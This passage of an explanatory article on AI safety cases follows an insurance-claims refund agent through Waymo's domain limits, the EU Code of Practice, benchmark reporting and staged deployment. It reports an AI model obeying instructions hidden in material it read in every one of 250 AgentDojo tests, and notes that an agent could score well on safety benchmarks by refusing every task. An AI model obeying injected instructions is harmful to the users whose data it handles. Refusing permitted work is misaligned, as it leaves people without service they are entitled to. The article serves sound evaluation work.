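The company can't test step 4 in the shop, but it can calculate that the error rate on incomplete claims could double, from 4% to 8%, before the overall rate reached 5%. Someone who has handled insurance claims can then judge whether a doubling is likely. A customer who returns a pair of shoes has to send them back, while a traveller can claim for a camera that was never in the suitcase. If such claims are common, the agent will face more convincing lies at the insurer than it did in the shop.

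The claims handler might also object to step 7 because a wrong rejection harms a customer who may have just lost everything they packed, while a wrong payment costs the insurer money. The insurer could set a separate limit for wrong rejections, and the company would then need to report the two kinds of error separately.

### Widening the operational design domain

The $500 limit, like a car's operational design domain, states the conditions under which the claim holds. Waymo described in 2020 how it limits its claims in this way. Each decision that its cars are ready covers a specific configuration of the driving system, on a particular vehicle, for a particular use, in one domain. When Waymo enters a new place, people first drive the cars. The system then drives with a trained operator at the wheel, and Waymo removes the operator only after a further review. In early 2020, its Arizona service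 provided 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, and only 5% to 10% of them were driverless.

UL 4600, a standard from Underwriters Laboratories and Edge Case Research for evaluating automated vehicles, is built around safety cases. As Waymo describes it, a company that follows the standard states its safety goals and argues from evidence that the vehicle meets them. The overall goal is a vehicle that is "acceptably safe", meaning free of unreasonable risk, since no form of transport is free of all risk. The standard doesn't prescribe a design process or a safety method, so it can be used for very different vehicles, but readers have to judge the strength of each argument themselves.

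When a company widens the domain in which a system operates, it has to justify again every step of the safety argument that depended on the old conditions. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads, originally limited them to 60 km/h. An amendment adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so braking from 130 km/h takes about 4.7 times the distance needed from 60 km/h. Any number of safe miles at 60 km/h can't show that the system's sensors detect obstacles far enough ahead at 130 km/h. Evidence that the system notices when the driver takes the wheel may need much less new work.

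A change in oversight also calls for a new safety argument, even if the car drives on the same streets. Waymo says it examines a car's abilities most closely before it removes the trained operator.

Raising the insurance agent's limit from $500 to $5,000 would affect most of the safety case, even though the software would not need to change. Larger claims may be incomplete more often (step 3), attract more determined fraud (step 4) and require decisions that small claims never do, such as valuing jewellery (step 5). The insurer would also have to reconsider whether it could tolerate errors in 5% of these larger claims (step 7). Steps 1 and 2 would still hold, since they describe only what happened in the shop.

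### The EU Code of Practice

A company that develops a large AI model has a harder problem, because thousands of other businesses may use the model in settings the developer never sees. Such developers can use the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The part on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models.

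Under this chapter, developers must make sure their model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has external validity if developers can use its results as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test environment. They can demonstrate this by documenting the environment, how varied it is and how it differs from the real world. They must also test the model the way they expect people to use it, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools.

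The chapter sets no numerical standard for how closely a test must resemble real use. A developer could perhaps satisfy the definition by describing a large difference between the two without measuring its effect. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) contains more detailed advice and compiles practices that may promote all three qualities.

The rules on keeping the argument up to date are more specific. Before releasing a model, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable. It must include a safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, if people start using the model in materially different ways, or if something materially undermines the external validity of the evaluations. Serious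 incidents and near misses can also require an update, even when they involve a similar model rather than the developer's own. For its most capable models, a developer must normally send an updated report at least every six months.

Developers can sometimes rely on evidence about another model. They first need a "safe reference model". It must have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must know enough about the reference model's design, behaviour and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

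- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

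The developer may then skip independent outside evaluation for that risk, though it must still do its own. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or arrange the outside evaluation it skipped.

The condition on benchmark scores makes most sense for deliberate misuse, because a model that knows less about weapons can give less help to someone trying to build one. It is less reassuring about mistakes, since a weaker model may misread an insurance claim more often. The condition on tendencies should cover such cases, but it mostly concerns differences the developer knows about, and a developer that has tested only one setting may not know of any. Allowing older models as references is also a weak point, because a period on the market without known trouble can replace a full assessment of those models.

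The code remains voluntary, but the law behind it is now enforceable. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

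The AI Office used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it made its first formal requests for information in late August, covering independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

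None of this would directly bind the company with the refund agent unless it also developed an advanced model, because the chapter covers models and not the products that other companies build on them. The AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, which will apply to systems used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance from 2 December 2027. An agent that only decides luggage claims does not assess risk or set prices for either kind of insurance.

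### What to report, and how to word it

Li and colleagues, in their review of 40 safety benchmarks for agents, proposed in May 2026 that every new benchmark should report at least eight things:

1. The threat that the benchmark covers, and what the agent has the authority to do.
2. How realistic the environment is, from invented tool results to live systems.
3. A measure that combines safety with usefulness.
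4. How often the agent refuses harmless tasks.
5. Harm scores that give more weight to more severe harm.
6. How much results vary between repeated runs, with 95% intervals.
7. How the testers checked the verdicts of any language model that acted as a judge.
8. How closely safety scores follow the underlying model's scores on capability benchmarks.

Few existing benchmarks would meet this standard. Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 40 measured safety alone, so an agent could do well on them by refusing every task. Only two gave more weight to severe harm. The last item on the list matters because an agent that resists an attack may just not be competent enough to carry out the attacker's instructions. In that case, its safety score could get worse when the developer installs a better model.

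A report could include all eight items and still not give the insurer the information it needs, because the list doesn't require testers to describe a target setting or to compare their results with incidents in real use. Li and colleagues say no benchmark has made that comparison. The company with the refund agent should therefore also report the mix of requests in its test, the error rate for each kind, and whether people checked the agent's work.

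Wording matters as well. Two conclusions that someone might draw from GPT-5.4's perfect InjecAgent score in the comparison by Li and colleagues are:

- **Overstated:** GPT-5.4 is safe against instructions hidden in the material it reads.
- **Correctly limited:** GPT-5.4 obeyed none of the hidden instructions in 50 InjecAgent tests, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7% on similar tests. On AgentDojo, which covers the same risk with different tasks, its failure rate was 100% over 250 tests.

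The 7% also needs a qualification, because the researchers used the first 25 cases of each of two kinds of attack, and the interval is calculated as if they were a random sample. The limited conclusion is longer, but a company that read it would not give GPT-5.4 access to strangers' emails based on the InjecAgent score.

### Deployment as a test of the prediction

Step 4 of the insurance case is a prediction, so the insurer can test it. Before the agent decides any real claims, the insurer should write down the error rate it expects and the result that would make it withdraw its safety claim. OpenAI did the first of these when it fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. The insurer can then expand the agent's use in stages and compare the results with the prediction at each stage.

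In the first stage, the agent and a clerk separately decide the same 1,000 luggage claims, and only the clerk's decision takes effect. A senior claims handler settles disagreements and reviews a sample of the claims on which the agent and clerk agreed. In the second stage, the agent makes the payments, while clerks approve every rejection and check one payment in ten. In the third, clerks check only a small random sample of all decisions.

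With a predicted rate of 2.6%, the company expects 26 errors in the first stage. Luck and the uncertainty in its own tests could plausibly move that number to anywhere between 14 and 38. It therefore commits to these rules:

- If the clerks find between 14 and 38 errors, the second stage begins.
- If they find more than 38, the company withdraws its claim and the agent decides no real cases.
- If they find fewer than 14, the company first checks whether the clerks and the senior handler missed some.
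- If the agent sends one customer's passport scan to another, the trial stops, whatever the error rate.

Suppose the clerks find 44 errors. The observed rate of 4.4% is below the 5% that the insurer will accept, but the 95% interval runs from about 3.3% to 5.9%, so the trial has not shown that the true rate is below 5%. The company's prediction of how often the agent would make ordinary errors on insurance claims has also failed, so the company has less reason to trust what the shop test suggested about rarer errors.

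Breaking the errors down by kind can show which assumption was wrong:

| Kind of claim | Claims expected | Claims observed | Errors expected | Errors observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 400 | 400 | 2 | 2 |
| Incomplete or contradictory | 600 | 600 | 24 | 42 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 26 | 44 |

The mix of claims was exactly as predicted, so step 3 holds up. The agent did as well as expected on complete claims, but its error rate on incomplete ones was 7% instead of the expected 4%. A difference that large would occur by chance only about once in 100 trials, so step 4 was probably wrong for incomplete claims.

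The company might read the 42 cases and find that 25 of them involved receipts in foreign currencies. It could then reasonably narrow the domain by excluding such claims from the agent's work. To show that the narrower version is safe, it would need a new prediction and a new set of claims, because it chose the exclusion to fit the original 1,000.

Each stage also has to be large enough to test the prediction. If the true error rate were twice the predicted one, a trial of 1,000 claims would exceed the limit of 38 errors about 97% of the time. A trial of 100 claims with a similar rule, where the company withdraws its claim after six or more errors, would detect the problem only about 42% of the time. A small pilot that stays within its error limit is therefore weak support for widening the agent's use.

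The comparisons should continue after the last stage, because conditions may change. An airline strike could bring many incomplete claims, or fraudsters could learn what kind of story the agent accepts. A new version of the model would put step 6 in doubt and might require a return to the first stage. Under the EU code, one example of a safety measure is to expand access gradually based on monitoring, and developers can gather the evidence through user feedback, incident reports and log analysis.

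### Guesswork in a formal layout

One objection to safety cases is that they can make guesswork look rigorous. In the insurance example, the table gives step 4 the same space as 4,000 graded requests, and a prediction of 2.6% looks like a measurement. Long arguments can also be weaker than they appear. If the seven steps were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only about 70%. Whoever writes the case usually wants to sell the product, too, and is unlikely to search hard for a faulty assumption that would undermine the argument.

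Without a safety case, the company would rely on the same assumptions, but nobody could see them. A salesperson who said that the agent "made errors in only 1.4% of 4,000 tests" would also be assuming that insurance claims resemble refund requests. Once step 4 is written down, a claims handler can point out that travellers lie about cameras, and the company can use the first 1,000 claims to check whether it was wrong. Marking each step as data or judgement also makes it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement.

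This reply works only if people who can recognise a bad assumption can read the case and have the power to act on it. Developers who follow the EU code must give the AI Office their full report, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public may see only a summary, from which developers can remove sensitive commercial information. If a model counts as "similarly safe or safer", developers don't have to publish even the summary. The AI Office's staff may then be the only people outside the company who can challenge the judgement that the two models are similarly safe.
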